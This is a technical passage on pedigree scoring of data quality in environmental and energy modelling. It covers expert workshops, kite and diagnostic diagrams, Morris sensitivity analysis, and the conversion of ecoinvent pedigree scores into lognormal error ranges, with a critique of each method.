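If there is no sensitivity analysis, the participants can shorten the list themselves. In the method of Kloprogge and colleagues, each participant ranks the seven assumptions that seem most important. The top choice gets seven points, the next six, and so on, and the organisers add up the points. One of their two groups found this too hard to do individually because its members did not know enough about the model, so they discussed the importance of each assumption together.

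PBL (2004) advises organisers to ask for a reason for every score and to keep it with the score. This seems essential, because a later reader can check a note that the figure comes from a single survey with a poor response rate, but can do little with only a 1 for method.

PBL also warns that people tend to be generous when they score numbers they or their institute produced. Trained facilitators and an open process help, but a small team labelling its own report may have neither, and should at least get someone else to score the numbers that matter most. Participants may also resist giving low scores because they take them as criticism of a colleague, but a low pedigree usually reflects the limits of what a field knows. An excellent researcher working on a question with no data will still get a low score, and a careless one in a mature field may get a high one, because pedigree scores do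 not measure the craftsmanship of individual results.

According to PBL, an interview takes one to five hours and a workshop should last a day to a day and a half. The growing-season and ozone groups had only four hours, and neither finished its cards, so the participants had to fill in the rest at home.

People who attend these workshops generally like them. In a survey after the TIMER workshop, 62% of respondents called it useful and 38% very useful, and all wanted more such workshops. Most of the nine people who returned a form after the growing-season and ozone workshops felt that their scores were meaningful rather than arbitrary, although three said the results hadn't surprised them. These answers are good evidence that experts find the discussion worthwhile, but much weaker evidence that the scores are right, since a group can have a good discussion and still misjudge the numbers.

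### Why experts give different scores

Two experts may score the same number differently because they understand the number or the criterion differently, because one does not know the subject well enough, or because both know it well but disagree about how good the evidence is. Organisers should try to remove the misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge, but keep the disagreement about the evidence.

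Discussion before scoring is the main remedy for misunderstandings. The ozone group discussed seven of its assumptions criterion by criterion, then ran out of time and scored another seven without discussion. Scores differed more for the undiscussed seven. The growing-season group also disagreed more than the ozone group. It had discussed the importance of its assumptions but did not go through the criteria systematically. However, it also had more members, which by itself makes a wide range of scores more likely.

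A coarse scale also creates differences between experts' scores. Kloprogge and colleagues originally used only the scores 0, 1 and 2, so two experts who both thought an assumption deserved 0.5 might have written 0 and 1. They later recommended a five-point scale, although the scale they printed has seven points, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. The scale to use is the one in PBL's catalogue, which runs from 0 to 4.

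A guess looks like any other score, so a card should let people leave a criterion blank and rate how well they know the subject. Participants rated their own competence on the TIMER cards, which proved useful when all three groups disagreed strongly about how far the figure for the world's initial gas resources depended on the estimator's preferences. The specialists in energy systems, and those who rated their own competence highly, also disagreed with one another, so a lack of knowledge about gas could not fully explain the disagreement.

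Disagreement of that kind should stay in the record. PBL suggests checking whether it comes from competing schools of thought. If it does, the analysts can run the calculation once with each school's preferred value and show readers how much the result changes. PBL admits that the method for assumptions offers no clear answer when people disagree extensively about the scores themselves. Publishing both sets of scores with their reasons is probably the best option then.

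Discussion may also remove disagreement that should have stayed. In the TIMER workshop, scores were closer within groups than across them, sometimes much closer. If the discussions had only cleared up misunderstandings, the three groups should have moved towards the same scores. Since they often did not, some of the agreement within each group probably came from its members influencing one another. A confident but mistaken speaker could have this effect, as could a good argument that only one group heard.

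Kloprogge and colleagues make the facilitator responsible for preventing a quick consensus. It would be more reliable to have participants score each card privately before and after the discussion, and to have the organisers keep both sets of scores. This would take a few more minutes per card but would show how much of the final agreement came from the discussion.

### Averages and kite diagrams

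The ozone workshop shows how an average can mislead. Five people scored the assumption that Dutch epidemiological data were adequate for the whole of the Netherlands. Their average score for the influence of time, money and other limits was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The only five scores that fit these figures are three 0s and two 2s. The average is close to 1, the score for a moderate influence, but nobody chose 1. Three people thought the analysts would have assumed something quite different with more resources, and two thought the limits hardly mattered.

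Averaging over the criteria also hides differences between them. The same assumption got 1.8 for plausibility and 0.2 for choice space, so the group thought it was plausible but had many alternatives. The average over all six criteria was 1.1, which suggests a mediocre assumption. The two separate scores are more useful for deciding what to do about it, because they point to trying some of the alternatives. Likewise, in the paint estimate, the grades of 0.8 for do-it-yourself sales and 0.7 for industrial sales give little indication that only one of the two had been properly checked against other data.

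Van der Sluijs and colleagues weighted the five TIMER criteria equally, which adds to the problem because, as they point out, the criteria that matter most may depend on the parameter. They recommend going back to the individual scores whenever the average marks a parameter as important.

A kite diagram shows a group's scores without averaging them. It has one axis for each criterion, with 0 at the centre and the maximum possible score at the outer edge. The area inside the group's lowest scores is green and represents strength that the whole group accepts. The area between the lowest and highest scores is amber and represents disagreement. The area beyond the highest scores is red and represents weakness that the whole group accepts. If a single low score has shrunk the green area, a light green area shows how far it would extend without that score.

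For assumptions, the diagram has a triangular segment for each criterion. The epidemiological assumption's segment for the influence of limits would be entirely amber, since the scores ran from 0 to 2. Its plausibility scores must have been four 2s and a 1, so that segment would be green halfway out and light green beyond. Its choice space scores must have been four 0s and a 1, so that segment would be amber halfway out and red beyond. A reader could see at a glance where the group agreed, which the average of 1.1 does not show.

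The diagrams have no special shade for a single high score, so one generous scorer can turn a red area amber even if everybody else sees a serious weakness. Large groups tend to produce a lot of amber because the chance of an extreme score rises with the number of scorers. Kloprogge and colleagues suggest adding a histogram of the scores in such cases.

The size of the coloured areas can also mislead. For n axes, the area of a kite with scores r₁ to rₙ is

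area = ½ · sin(360°/n) · (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁).

Halving all the scores divides the area by four, so a number that gets 2 out of 4 on every criterion has a diagram that is only a quarter green. The area also depends on the order of the axes. With four axes, the scores (4,4,0,0) fill a quarter of the diagram, but (4,0,4,0) fill none of it, although both have a grade of 0.5. Using separate segments removes the effect of order, but halving the scores still divides the area by four. Reading the scores along the axes is safer than comparing the areas.

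### Whether independent scorers agree

Quality labels are of little use unless different groups of competent people would give the same number roughly the same pedigree. This seems to have hardly been tested. The closest evidence comes from the TIMER workshop, where three groups scored the same cards. Their scores were reasonably consistent for some parameters, which Van der Sluijs and colleagues take as a sign that those scores are meaningful. Other parameters produced considerable disagreement both within and between groups, which they take to mean that the field knows less about those parameters.

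Both readings are plausible, but together they make it hard to show that the method has failed, because agreement is taken as support for the scores and disagreement as a finding about the parameter. To tell whether the field is unsettled or the matrix is unreliable, experts would also need to score some numbers whose basis is not in dispute, such as a well-kept sales record and an admitted guess. If experts who had not spoken to one another gave those numbers very different scores, the matrix would be at fault.

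Such a test would take fairly little work. About twenty experts could score the same thirty numbers separately, and the organisers could calculate a statistic such as weighted kappa, which measures how far scorers agree beyond chance and gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones. The ozone group did score seven assumptions without discussing them, but it had only five people, which is too few to conclude much, and Kloprogge and colleagues call their own comparisons preliminary.

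Small differences between the TIMER grades mean little. Most of the averages were between 0.3 and 0.6, partly because high and low scores cancelled out. Because the range was so narrow and the scorers disagreed so much, it would be unwise to rank a parameter graded 0.5 above one graded 0.4. The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 in the paint inputs is much more likely to remain if different people do the scoring.

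## Finding the weak numbers that drive a result

A guessed number does little harm if the calculation hardly responds to it. In the Dutch paint estimate, the thinner that people add to do-it-yourself paint had the lowest grade, 0.25, but Van der Sluijs and colleagues left it off their list of important uncertainties. At the top they put the solvent content of imported paint, which had almost the same grade, 0.3, but could change the emissions total much more.

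Inputs are a concern when they have both a low grade and a large influence on the result. A wide error range alone is not a concern, because a well-measured quantity such as a river's flow may really vary that much.

### The diagnostic diagram

A diagnostic diagram shows each input as a point. Its height is the input's influence on the result, and its horizontal position is the grade, from 1 at the left to 0 at the right. The most worrying inputs, those with high influence and a low grade, therefore appear at the top right, which van der Sluijs and colleagues call the danger zone.

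| | High grade (left) | Low grade (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Large influence (top) | Report the range and plan for it | Danger zone: improve the input or warn readers about it |
| Small influence (bottom) | Leave it alone | Probably harmless for this result |

Van der Sluijs and colleagues hold that the uncertainty at the top left is a property of the world and does not come from gaps in knowledge. This slightly overstates the case. A small survey that measures the right thing directly gets 3 out of 4 for its empirical basis, so it can have a high grade and still have a wide range that a bigger survey would narrow.

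The corners have no sharp borders, and an input's height depends on which result the analyst has chosen. In a model, the price of natural gas might hardly affect a country's total emissions but largely determine its electricity bills. An analyst who uses the model for both results needs two diagrams.

### Measuring influence

Monte Carlo analysis starts with a probability distribution for each input, which experts often have to supply. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the calculation and stores the result, then repeats this thousands of times. For the paint estimate, 95% of the results were within 15% of the average of 52 kilotonnes of solvent fumes in 1998.

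The stored runs also show which inputs matter. The analyst ranks the n runs by the value of one input, ranks them again by the result, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a run's two ranks. A rank correlation ρ near 1 or −1 means that the input has a strong influence, and a ρ near 0 usually means that it has little. The exception is an input whose middle values give the highest results, since the rise and the fall can cancel out. If the inputs are independent, squaring each ρ and scaling the squares to add up to 1 gives a rough share of the variance for each input. The paint diagram had shares of the variance on its vertical axis.

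This works badly for the inputs that matter most here, because the distribution of a guessed number is also a guess. Suppose two inputs each contribute half of the variance of a sum. If an overconfident expert gives one of them a range half as wide as it should be, its variance falls to a quarter and its share falls from 50% to 20%. The input then moves down the diagram, away from the danger zone. The ±15% for the paint estimate has the same weakness, because part of it comes from the ranges given to inputs graded 0.3.

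The statistician Max Morris published a method in 1991 that needs only a lowest and a highest value for each input. The analyst rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and picks a random starting point. One input then moves by a fixed step Δ while the others stay where they are, and the change in the result y gives that input's elementary effect:

EE = [y(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − y(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₖ)] / Δ.

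Next, another input moves from the new position, and so on until each has moved once. The analyst repeats the process from other random starting points. The average size of an input's effects, ignoring their signs, measures its influence. If the effects vary a lot between starting points, the input's influence depends on its own value or those of the other inputs.

Many starting points are necessary because an input can look unimportant from just one. In an energy model with very cheap coal, the cost of solar panels may have no effect on emissions because none are built. With expensive coal, the same cost could determine how quickly emissions fall. Someone who varied each input only around its default value would miss this if coal was cheap by default.

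For k inputs and r starting points, the method takes r(k + 1) runs. With ten starting points, a model with 300 inputs needs 3,010 runs. Trying every combination of two values for each input would take 2³⁰⁰. A model with a dozen inputs, as an AI scenario might have, needs 130 runs with the same ten starting points.

### From hundreds of inputs to three

The Dutch emissions inventory contained 419 combinations of emission source and activity. Analysts obtained expert scores for 31 clusters of these and identified three problem sources. Validation scores were poor throughout.

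TIMER, the Dutch energy model, was a harder case because its parts interact. Van der Sluijs and colleagues used the Morris method to vary its 300 input variables from half to one and a half times their default values, and recorded the effect on projected carbon dioxide emissions. About a third of the inputs had a substantial influence, and the influence of many of these depended on the values of other inputs. The most influential inputs included population, economic activity, the size and cost of fossil fuel resources, and the rate at which technologies get cheaper.

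After the experts had scored the 39 inputs on the shortened list, three were close to the danger zone:

- **Structural change**, the shift of an economy towards activities that use more or less energy. It strongly affects the demand for energy, but TIMER represented it in a highly simplified way, with little theory or data behind it and hardly any validation.
- **The population scenario.** Its basis was slightly better on average, but still only moderate.
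- **Autonomous energy efficiency improvement**, the yearly gain in efficiency that happens whatever the price of energy. Experts disagreed about this one, and their scores ran from weak to moderate.

The heights of these points depend on the decision to vary every input by the same 50%. Nobody expects the world's population in twenty years to be half of what demographers project. If ±15% is more realistic and emissions respond roughly in proportion, population should have less than a third of the influence that the analysis gave it. The point for an input that could be wrong by a factor of ten, on the other hand, is too low. It would be better to give each input a range that its critics would accept, then run the analysis again with the ranges of all the low-graded inputs doubled. Any input that moves into the danger zone on the second run needs attention too.

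The choice of scenario also matters, and the TIMER analysis used only one, with its own assumptions about growth and technology. *Incorporating deep uncertainty into the elementary effects method* (2016) extends Morris's method to look for results that hold under very different future conditions.

British researchers later used the same combination of Morris analysis and expert scores on ESME, a model that informs the UK government's energy policy. *Unpacking uncertainty in the modelling process for energy policy making* (Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the danger zone contained the amount of bioenergy available and the speed at which industry could deploy carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from chimneys and buries it. British climate plans relied on both. Most energy models have never had this kind of check. The paper cites a 2018 review which found that only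 about 5% of studies with this type of model assessed quantifiable uncertainty at all.

When most assumptions fall in the danger zone, the diagram can't be used to set priorities. This happened in a workshop that Vaughan and Gough reported in 2016, where 18 experts judged nine assumptions that climate scenarios make about removing carbon dioxide from the air with bioenergy and carbon capture. The result is still a good reason to distrust the scenarios.

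Research on an input in the danger zone should raise its grade but may not narrow its spread. Van der Sluijs and colleagues thought energy modelling was at an early stage, in which more research might reveal complications that nobody had allowed for. They concluded that the level of uncertainty is a poor measure of a field's progress. A study of structural change that widens the range may still have been worth paying for.

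### When analysts cannot vary an assumption

The Dutch forecast of deaths and emergency hospital admissions from ozone came from a chain of calculations. Analysts used scenarios for population and the economy to estimate emissions of the gases that form ozone. A smog model turned the emissions into ozone concentrations on a grid of 50-kilometre squares, using the weather of a particularly bad year. The analysts then counted the people of each age in each square and applied relative risks from two Dutch health studies. A relative risk is the rate of illness or death in an exposed group divided by the rate in an unexposed one.

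Many of the assumptions in such a chain can't be tested by changing a number. PBL explains that testing them often means building a new model, so the experts who score an assumption's pedigree also estimate its influence on the result. The analysts had found 18 assumptions in the ozone chain, and the five experts at the workshop added six. Fourteen of the 24 received at least one vote as among the most important.

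The table gives eight of the 14, with the scores that Kloprogge and colleagues published. Both columns run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the strongest influence in one column and the best grade in the other.

| Assumption | Influence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| In the step from ozone to health effects, only the relative risk is uncertain | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| The background concentration of ozone around the world stays constant | 0.8 | 0.3 |
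| Today's worst weather for smog will still be the worst in future | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Emission factors and growth develop in step across Europe | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Ozone spreads evenly within each grid square | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Changes in the mix of air pollution do not alter the relative risk | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Emissions abroad are the same in both economic scenarios | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Ozone directly causes deaths | 0.4 | 0.65 |

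Kloprogge and colleagues named the first four as the weak links. The assumption about emissions abroad had the lowest grade of all 14, but the experts thought it had only a moderate influence. They thought the assumption about the mix of air pollution was as influential as any other, but fairly well founded.

The cut after four is somewhat arbitrary. The assumption that ozone spreads evenly is only just outside the group, and a shorter account by van der Sluijs and colleagues lists only the first two. With five experts and scores this close, it would be safer to treat all five assumptions as weak.

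The top assumption also shows an advantage of asking experts. Dropping it would widen the error range around the forecast number of deaths but leave the number itself unchanged, so someone who varied inputs and watched only that number would not have found it. It was one of the six assumptions that the experts added to the list.

These influence scores are guesses, though, and the experts differed about them. Nobody seems to have compared them with model runs, even where that would have been fairly easy. For instance, analysts could probably run a smog model with several different background concentrations without much rebuilding. PBL recommends that analysts at least do a sensitivity analysis of the weak links after a workshop. They can also replace a weak assumption, or run the chain with several alternatives and publish all the results.

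### What the model leaves out

A diagnostic diagram measures an input's influence inside the model, which may be quite different from its real influence. TIMER's nuclear depletion multiplier concerns how nuclear power gets more expensive as its fuel runs low. Its grade ranged from almost nothing to weak, and its influence was moderate. Van der Sluijs and colleagues point out that when the theory and data behind an input are this poor, the model probably represents the process poorly too, and a better representation could make the input more influential. If the model let fuel costs rise smoothly while the real market had sudden shortages, changing the multiplier would have much less effect in the model than a shortage would have in the world.

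This makes the bottom right corner less safe than it looks. An input there may be unimportant, or the model may be too crude to show its importance, and the diagram looks the same either way. An input with a grade close to 0 deserves a second look even if its influence seems small. Somebody who knows the subject has to do this, because more runs of the same model cannot distinguish the two cases.

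Some assumptions never get a point on the diagram because they are part of the model's equations. Lo Piano and colleagues describe an example from Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the United States planned to bury nuclear waste. The official safety model had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. It treated the rock as uniform, with no fast routes for water, which moved through it at less than 10 millimetres a year. At that speed, water would need tens of thousands of years to reach the waste, 300 metres down. Investigators then found chlorine-36 at that depth, apparently from nuclear weapons tests before 1963, which meant that some water had got there in less than 50 years.

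Varying the speed would not have revealed that water might make the journey in 50 years. Speeds of 5 to 15 millimetres a year, half to one and a half times the original 10, give journey times of 60,000 to 20,000 years. A 50-year journey would require 6 metres a year, 600 times the original speed, and no sensible analyst would have entered that for uniform rock. Later measurements cast doubt on the chlorine-36 evidence, so the fast routes may not exist, but the model could not have represented them if they did.

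A missing connection is just as hard to find. According to Lo Piano and colleagues, the link that should have carried economic results back to the demand model in the IIASA energy study failed, so the repeated calculations left out costs and limits on extraction. No input represented that link, so an analyst could have varied every number in the study without discovering the failure.

PBL notes that most published pedigree assessments dealt with inputs and parameters, so they too have mostly missed the effect of model structure. One remedy is to compare models that different teams have built. In *Uncertainty assessment of the IMAGE/TIMER B1 CO2 emissions scenario*, Sluijs, Potting and colleagues (2002) compared the results of the six energy models behind the IPCC's emission scenarios to get some idea of how much a model's structure mattered. The comparison can reveal only the points on which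 the teams made different choices.

Lo Piano and colleagues also recommend sensitivity auditing, a seven-point checklist that Andrea Saltelli and others published in 2013. It includes questions that running the model can't answer, such as whether the model addresses the right problem and whether somebody narrowed the input ranges to make the result look more certain. At Yucca Mountain, one such question was whether institutions would keep up careful maintenance and inspection for as long as the waste needed them. The safety model didn't account for this, though it might matter more than most of the model's parameters.

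Analysts can at least list such assumptions beside the diagram, each with its own pedigree, and ask outsiders what is missing. They should show the outsiders the equations as well as the table of inputs, because an assumption like uniform rock appears only in the equations.

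## Turning pedigree scores into wider error ranges

Life cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental effects, from the extraction of its raw materials to its disposal. The estimate for a loaf of bread may draw on thousands of numbers, such as the diesel a tractor burns per hectare and the electricity a mill uses per tonne of flour.

Nobody can hold a workshop on each of these numbers, and many come from a single source without an error range. If a simulation treats a missing range as zero, the worst-documented numbers look exact. Practitioners therefore convert pedigree scores into error ranges, which a computer can do for a whole database.

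### Five indicators for borrowed data

Weidema and Wesnæs (1996), in *Data quality management for life cycle inventories*, adapted pedigree scoring to this field and tried it on the energy used to produce a kilogram of rye bread. Their five indicators are reliability (how the number was obtained), completeness (how well the sample covers the market), and temporal, geographical and technological correlation (how closely the data match the time, place and technology under study). Scores run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the opposite direction to NUSAP.

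The version below, slightly shortened, comes from the 2013 guidelines of ecoinvent, a Swiss database that has used such a matrix since 2005:

| Score | Reliability | Completeness | Temporal | Geographical | Technological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified measurements | All relevant sites, over an adequate period | Less than 3 years' difference | Area under study | Firms, processes and materials under study |
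| 2 | Verified but partly assumed, or measured but unverified | More than half the sites, over an adequate period | Less than 6 years | Average of a larger area that includes it | Same technology, other firms |
| 3 | Unverified, partly from qualified estimates | Far fewer than half the sites, or more than half over shorter periods | Less than 10 years | Area with similar production conditions | Same process, different technology |
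| 4 | Qualified estimate, such as an industry expert's | One site, or some sites over shorter periods | Less than 15 years | Area with slightly similar conditions | Related process or material |
| 5 | Unqualified estimate | Unknown, or a few sites over shorter periods | Unknown, or 15 years or more | Unknown or distinctly different area | Related process in a laboratory or with different technology |

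Some of these descriptions are easier to apply than those in the Dutch matrices, since anyone can count the years between two dates. But the matrix has no column for theory or for whether specialists accept the number. It suits data measured in one place and used in another. The correlation scores depend on the study using the data, so a figure for Swiss mills might get a 1 for geography in a study of Swiss bread and a 5 in a study of Nigerian bread.

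### From scores to a range

The conversion assumes that each number has a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The number is never negative, and it is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the geometric standard deviation (GSD) is e^σ. About 95% of values lie between the median divided by GSD² and the median multiplied by GSD². If GSD² is 2, a median of 100 has a 95% range of 50 to 200, written ×/÷2.

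Each score adds some variance to the logarithm:

σ² = σ_b² + σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄² + σ₅², and GSD² = e^(2σ).

The first term, σ_b², is the basic uncertainty, which covers the variation and measurement error that remain even when every score is 1. When analysts have a sample, they calculate it from that. Otherwise they use a default, such as 0.0006 for electricity use or carbon dioxide, 0.12 for transport and 0.65 for carbon monoxide. Carbon dioxide has a low default because its emissions follow from the amount of fuel burned, whereas carbon monoxide emissions depend heavily on engine maintenance.

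The other five terms come from the scores, and a score of 1 adds nothing. The table below gives each value in the older form, e^(2σ), followed by the ecoinvent variance in brackets. The older form is the range that the score would give if it were the only source of uncertainty.

| Indicator | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.05 (0.0006) | 1.10 (0.002) | 1.20 (0.008) | 1.50 (0.04) |
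| Completeness | 1.02 (0.0001) | 1.05 (0.0006) | 1.10 (0.002) | 1.20 (0.008) |
| Temporal | 1.03 (0.0002) | 1.10 (0.002) | 1.20 (0.008) | 1.50 (0.04) |
| Geographical | 1.01 (0.000025) | 1.02 (0.0001) | 1.05 (0.0006) | 1.10 (0.002) |
| Technological | 1.05 (0.0006) | 1.20 (0.008) | 1.50 (0.04) | 2.00 (0.12) |

Suppose the mills in a region used 100 kWh of electricity per tonne of flour last year. The figure comes from unverified meter readings (2) at more than half of the mills (2), and it matches the study's time, place and technology (1, 1, 1). The variance is 0.0006 + 0.0006 + 0.0001 = 0.0013, so σ is 0.036 and GSD² is 1.07, which gives a range of 93 to 107 kWh.

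Suppose that somebody with no special knowledge guessed the 100 kWh, and the figure gets a 5 on every indicator. The variance is 0.0006 + 0.04 + 0.008 + 0.04 + 0.002 + 0.12 = 0.2106, so σ is 0.46, GSD² is 2.5 and the range is 40 to 250 kWh. The worst possible scores therefore widen the range of an almost exact number to only ×/÷2.5.

### Guesses that could be wrong tenfold

This may be wide enough for a mill's electricity, because even someone guessing carelessly knows roughly how much machines use, but it is far too narrow for a quantity that nobody has measured. With a σ of 0.46, an error of a factor of ten or more is at least five standard deviations from the median and has a probability of about one in two million, so an analyst who relied on the default factors would in effect rule it out.

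If a guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, treating that as a 95% range gives its logarithm a variance of about 1.33. The worst pedigree scores together contribute less than a sixth of that, so the analyst has to enter the tenfold range as the basic uncertainty. Adding the worst scores then widens the range only from ×/÷10 to ×/÷12. If the tenfold range already allowed for the poor evidence, adding the scores counts the same uncertainty twice.

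Other guidance has adopted the small factors. GHG Protocol's *Quantitative Inventory Uncertainty*, written for companies calculating their products' greenhouse gas emissions, uses four quality levels with the same worst values. It recommends rating a number as poor when too little is known about it, to be conservative. But the error range for electricity or raw materials is capped at ×/÷2.5, so this advice is conservative only if the true value is unlikely to be further off than that.

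### Testing the factors against data

The original factors were expert judgements. Ciroth (2012) set out to replace them with values derived from data in *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*. The sources included pollution records from European factories, German and American models of vehicle emissions, North American transport statistics, and the weights of yoghurt pots in Berlin supermarkets.

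For each indicator, Ciroth first calculated the GSD of the data that scored 1. He then added the data that scored 2, then 3 and so on, and recalculated the GSD each time. He divided each new GSD by the first to get the factor for that score. For technological correlation, the first group contained mid-sized diesel cars that met one emission standard and were driven in cities. Later groups added other roads, other engine sizes and standards, old cars, and finally petrol cars. The GSD of the last group was 2.8 times that of the first.

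Ciroth's factors are GSDs, so they need squaring before comparison with the older factors. The worst technology score then has a factor of 7.8, compared with the older factor of 2.0. Ciroth described the new factors as not so different from the old ones, with some exceptions, but he seems to have compared them without squaring his own.

The reliability indicator matters most for guesses, and it gave the strangest results. In the European factory records, measured emissions varied more than estimated ones. Ciroth's explanation is that estimators tend to choose similar round numbers, such as 50 km for a transport distance, whereas real distances vary. The estimates vary little because the estimators think alike, and their shared figure could be badly wrong. Ciroth divided the larger GSD by the smaller whenever the worse data varied less, so this result still produced a factor above 1.

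A German database of industrial processes gave a ratio of 43.6 for unqualified estimates. Ciroth judged this "probably too high" and left the cell empty. That seems reasonable, because the groups mixed very different processes, but unqualified estimates still had no factor based on data. He points out that a sound test would need both a measurement and an estimate of the same quantity.

The journal version, *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent* (Ciroth, Muller and colleagues, 2013), presents the work as an answer to a main objection to the method, its lack of an empirical basis. The answer is at best partial, because the completeness factors come from yoghurt pots alone and much of the other evidence comes from transport. The data also give reason to doubt that the five indicators are independent. Between 1990 and 2008, the age of the data changed the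 GSD by about 12% for Canadian road transport but only 1% for shipping, probably because road vehicles had changed more. An analyst who marks old car data down for both age and technology may therefore be counting the same problem twice.

Muller, Lesage and Samson (2016), in *Giving a scientific basis for uncertainty factors*, used 68 sources with 23,200 data points. They kept the method of comparing larger and smaller groups but combined the results with the expert judgements by Bayesian updating, which revises a prior belief using data. The prior was a distribution centred on the existing ecoinvent factor. The result lies between the prior and the data, closer to whichever has the narrower distribution. For the worst geographical score, the prior factor was 1.10, the estimate from the data was 9.49 and the updated factor was 2.30.

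How far the data changed a factor depended on how confident the experts had been. Nobody had recorded that confidence, so Muller and colleagues had to assume it, and for some factors the choice made a large difference. The basic factor for the finest dust from industrial processes, originally 3, became 3.7 under one assumption and 18.7 under another. They also had to assume a sample size for the worst completeness score, because its factor came from a statistical formula that needs one and the score means completeness is unknown. A sample size of one would have given a factor of more than three billion, so they used a sample size of five.

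The data probably also overstate some errors, because the manufacturing group combined cement works with paper mills, and an analyst who needs a figure for cement would not pick one for paper. In some results, a worse score also widens the range less than a better one. The updated factor for geography is 2.36 at a score of 4 and 2.30 at a score of 5.

Another problem makes both sets of factors too low. Suppose the best data have a range of ×/÷2 and the larger group has ×/÷3. Dividing gives a factor of 1.5. But the formula adds the squares of the logarithms, so combining 2 with 1.5 gives

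exp √(ln² 2 + ln² 1.5) = 2.2,

although the data had a range of 3. The factor would have to be about 2.3 to reproduce the 3. Anyone who derives new factors should subtract the variances of the two groups instead of dividing their GSDs.

The lognormal assumption was easier to relax. Stéphanie Muller contributed a chapter to Ciroth's report with formulas for other distributions, including the normal, uniform and triangular. They use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a symmetric distribution,

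CV_total = √(CV_basic² + CV_scores²).

The formulas leave the shape of the distribution unchanged, which can produce impossible values. In one of Muller's examples, the worst scores widened a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 to a standard deviation of 0.82, giving about a 3% chance of a negative value. A lognormal distribution is safer for an emission or a weight because it allows only positive values.

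### What practitioners think, and whether they agree

Qin, Cucurachi and Suh (2020), in *Perceived uncertainties of characterization in LCA*, surveyed 47 life cycle assessment experts. They found that 49% approved of using pedigree scores to estimate uncertainty and 26% disapproved. Among those who knew the method and had at least six years' experience, 38% disapproved, compared with 5% of the others. Critics mostly objected to the lack of empirical support, while supporters thought the method was useful when there was no other information.

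The experts also gave their own GSD for each score without seeing ecoinvent's. Qin and colleagues tested the experts on two known distributions, including the weight of American men, and used the results to adjust their answers. But Qin and colleagues took the GSD of men's weight to be 1.07, which would put 95% of men within about 14% of the median. That range is clearly too narrow, so the adjustment probably reduced the experts' answers too much.

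Putting the worst scores from each set of factors into the same formula gives very different ranges:

| Factors | Range from the worst scores |
|---|---|
| ecoinvent, from expert judgement | ×/÷2.5 |
| Muller and colleagues, updated | ×/÷5.9 |
| Qin and colleagues, after adjustment | ×/÷7.5 |
| Ciroth, with a score of 4 where 5 has no factor | ×/÷11 |
| Muller and colleagues, from data alone | ×/÷49 |

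The original factors are almost certainly too small. According to ecoinvent's own guidelines, the factors for reliability and technology may be too low. Qin and colleagues also cite a 2018 comparison with detailed data on American crops, in which the ecoinvent method greatly underestimated the uncertainty in farm inputs. Choosing between the other rows is much harder, because no row is based on comparing guesses with true values.

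There is better evidence that people can apply the scores consistently. In *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory*, Weidema (1998) had seven people score the same ten datasets, which tested consistency more directly than the Dutch energy workshop did. They agreed on most scores and usually chose neighbouring ones where they differed. Weidema traced the causes of the differences and revised the matrix.

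Seven scorers and ten datasets are a small sample, and a one-point difference in score can matter, since moving from 4 to 5 on technology triples the variance. Ciroth found the technology scores the hardest to assign. He could not tell, for example, whether a bus counts as a process related to a car. Agreement on the scores also does not show that the factors are the right size.

### Whether quality belongs in the range

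The strongest reason to convert scores into ranges is that the scores then become part of the calculation, whereas a grade printed beside the result matters only if somebody reads it. In a comparison of two products, poor data widen the ranges of both results, and an apparent difference may disappear. Conversion also handles long chains better than the weakest-link rule for grades, because the uncertainty accumulates. If six numbers with the worst scores are multiplied together and their errors are independent, the result has a range of ×/÷9.4.

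Converting pedigree scores into a range hides where the doubt came from, which NUSAP was meant to keep visible. By the ecoinvent defaults, a transport figure with perfect scores has a variance of 0.12 and a range of ×/÷2. An electricity figure with a 5 for technology and perfect scores otherwise has a variance of 0.1206 and the same range. Better data would narrow the electricity range, but the transport range comes mostly from real variation between journeys.

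Widening the range also treats every weakness in the data as random error. Old emissions data for a technology that has steadily become cleaner are likely to be too high, so the median should be lowered. Weidema and Wesnæs recognised that low quality can change the mean as well as the uncertainty, but the standard conversion leaves the median unchanged. The ecoinvent guidelines also exclude model errors and undetected human mistakes from the range. Readers may well assume that a range of ×/÷2.5 covers these too, because it looks like a statistical result.

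An error range based on pedigree scores can hide how poor some of the data are. An example in the GHG Protocol guidance puts the emissions from a toner cartridge, including the paper it prints on, at 155 kg, with a range of 141 to 170, or about 10% either way. Paper makes up 41% of the total, yet the figure for emissions per kilogram of paper was rated poor on four of the five indicators.

The range is also wrong. The inputs' contributions add up to 0.14, which is the variance of the logarithm, but the guidance labels this sum GSD², which cannot be less than 1. The correct GSD² is e^(2√0.14), or 2.1, so the range should run from about 73 to 330 kg. If the ratings had appeared beside the result, readers would at least have had a reason to doubt the narrow range.

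Merging the scores into the ranges can also lead to double counting in the diagnostic diagram. If an analyst measures influence with the merged ranges, a poor score moves an input up as well as to the right. The analyst should measure influence with ranges that leave the scores out.

A number can have both a range and a label. The current ecoinvent format has separate fields for the variance with and without the pedigree scores, so a program can use the wider range while a reader inspects the narrower one. Version 2 could not store the basic uncertainty separately, and the database's managers later had to work backwards to recover it. GHG Protocol likewise asks companies to disclose all the scores along with the results. For a guess, it would help to publish the scores and the range before and after widening.

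Many analysts use the scores without converting them. *Integrated environmental and nutritional efficiencies of local foods in Indonesia*, for example, presents the average score for each food as a description of data quality and does not turn it into a range. A plain average hides a single bad score, but *A framework for increasing the availability of life cycle inventory data* uses a formula that gives extra weight to the worst one:

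score = (sum of the five scores + 4 × the worst score) / 9.

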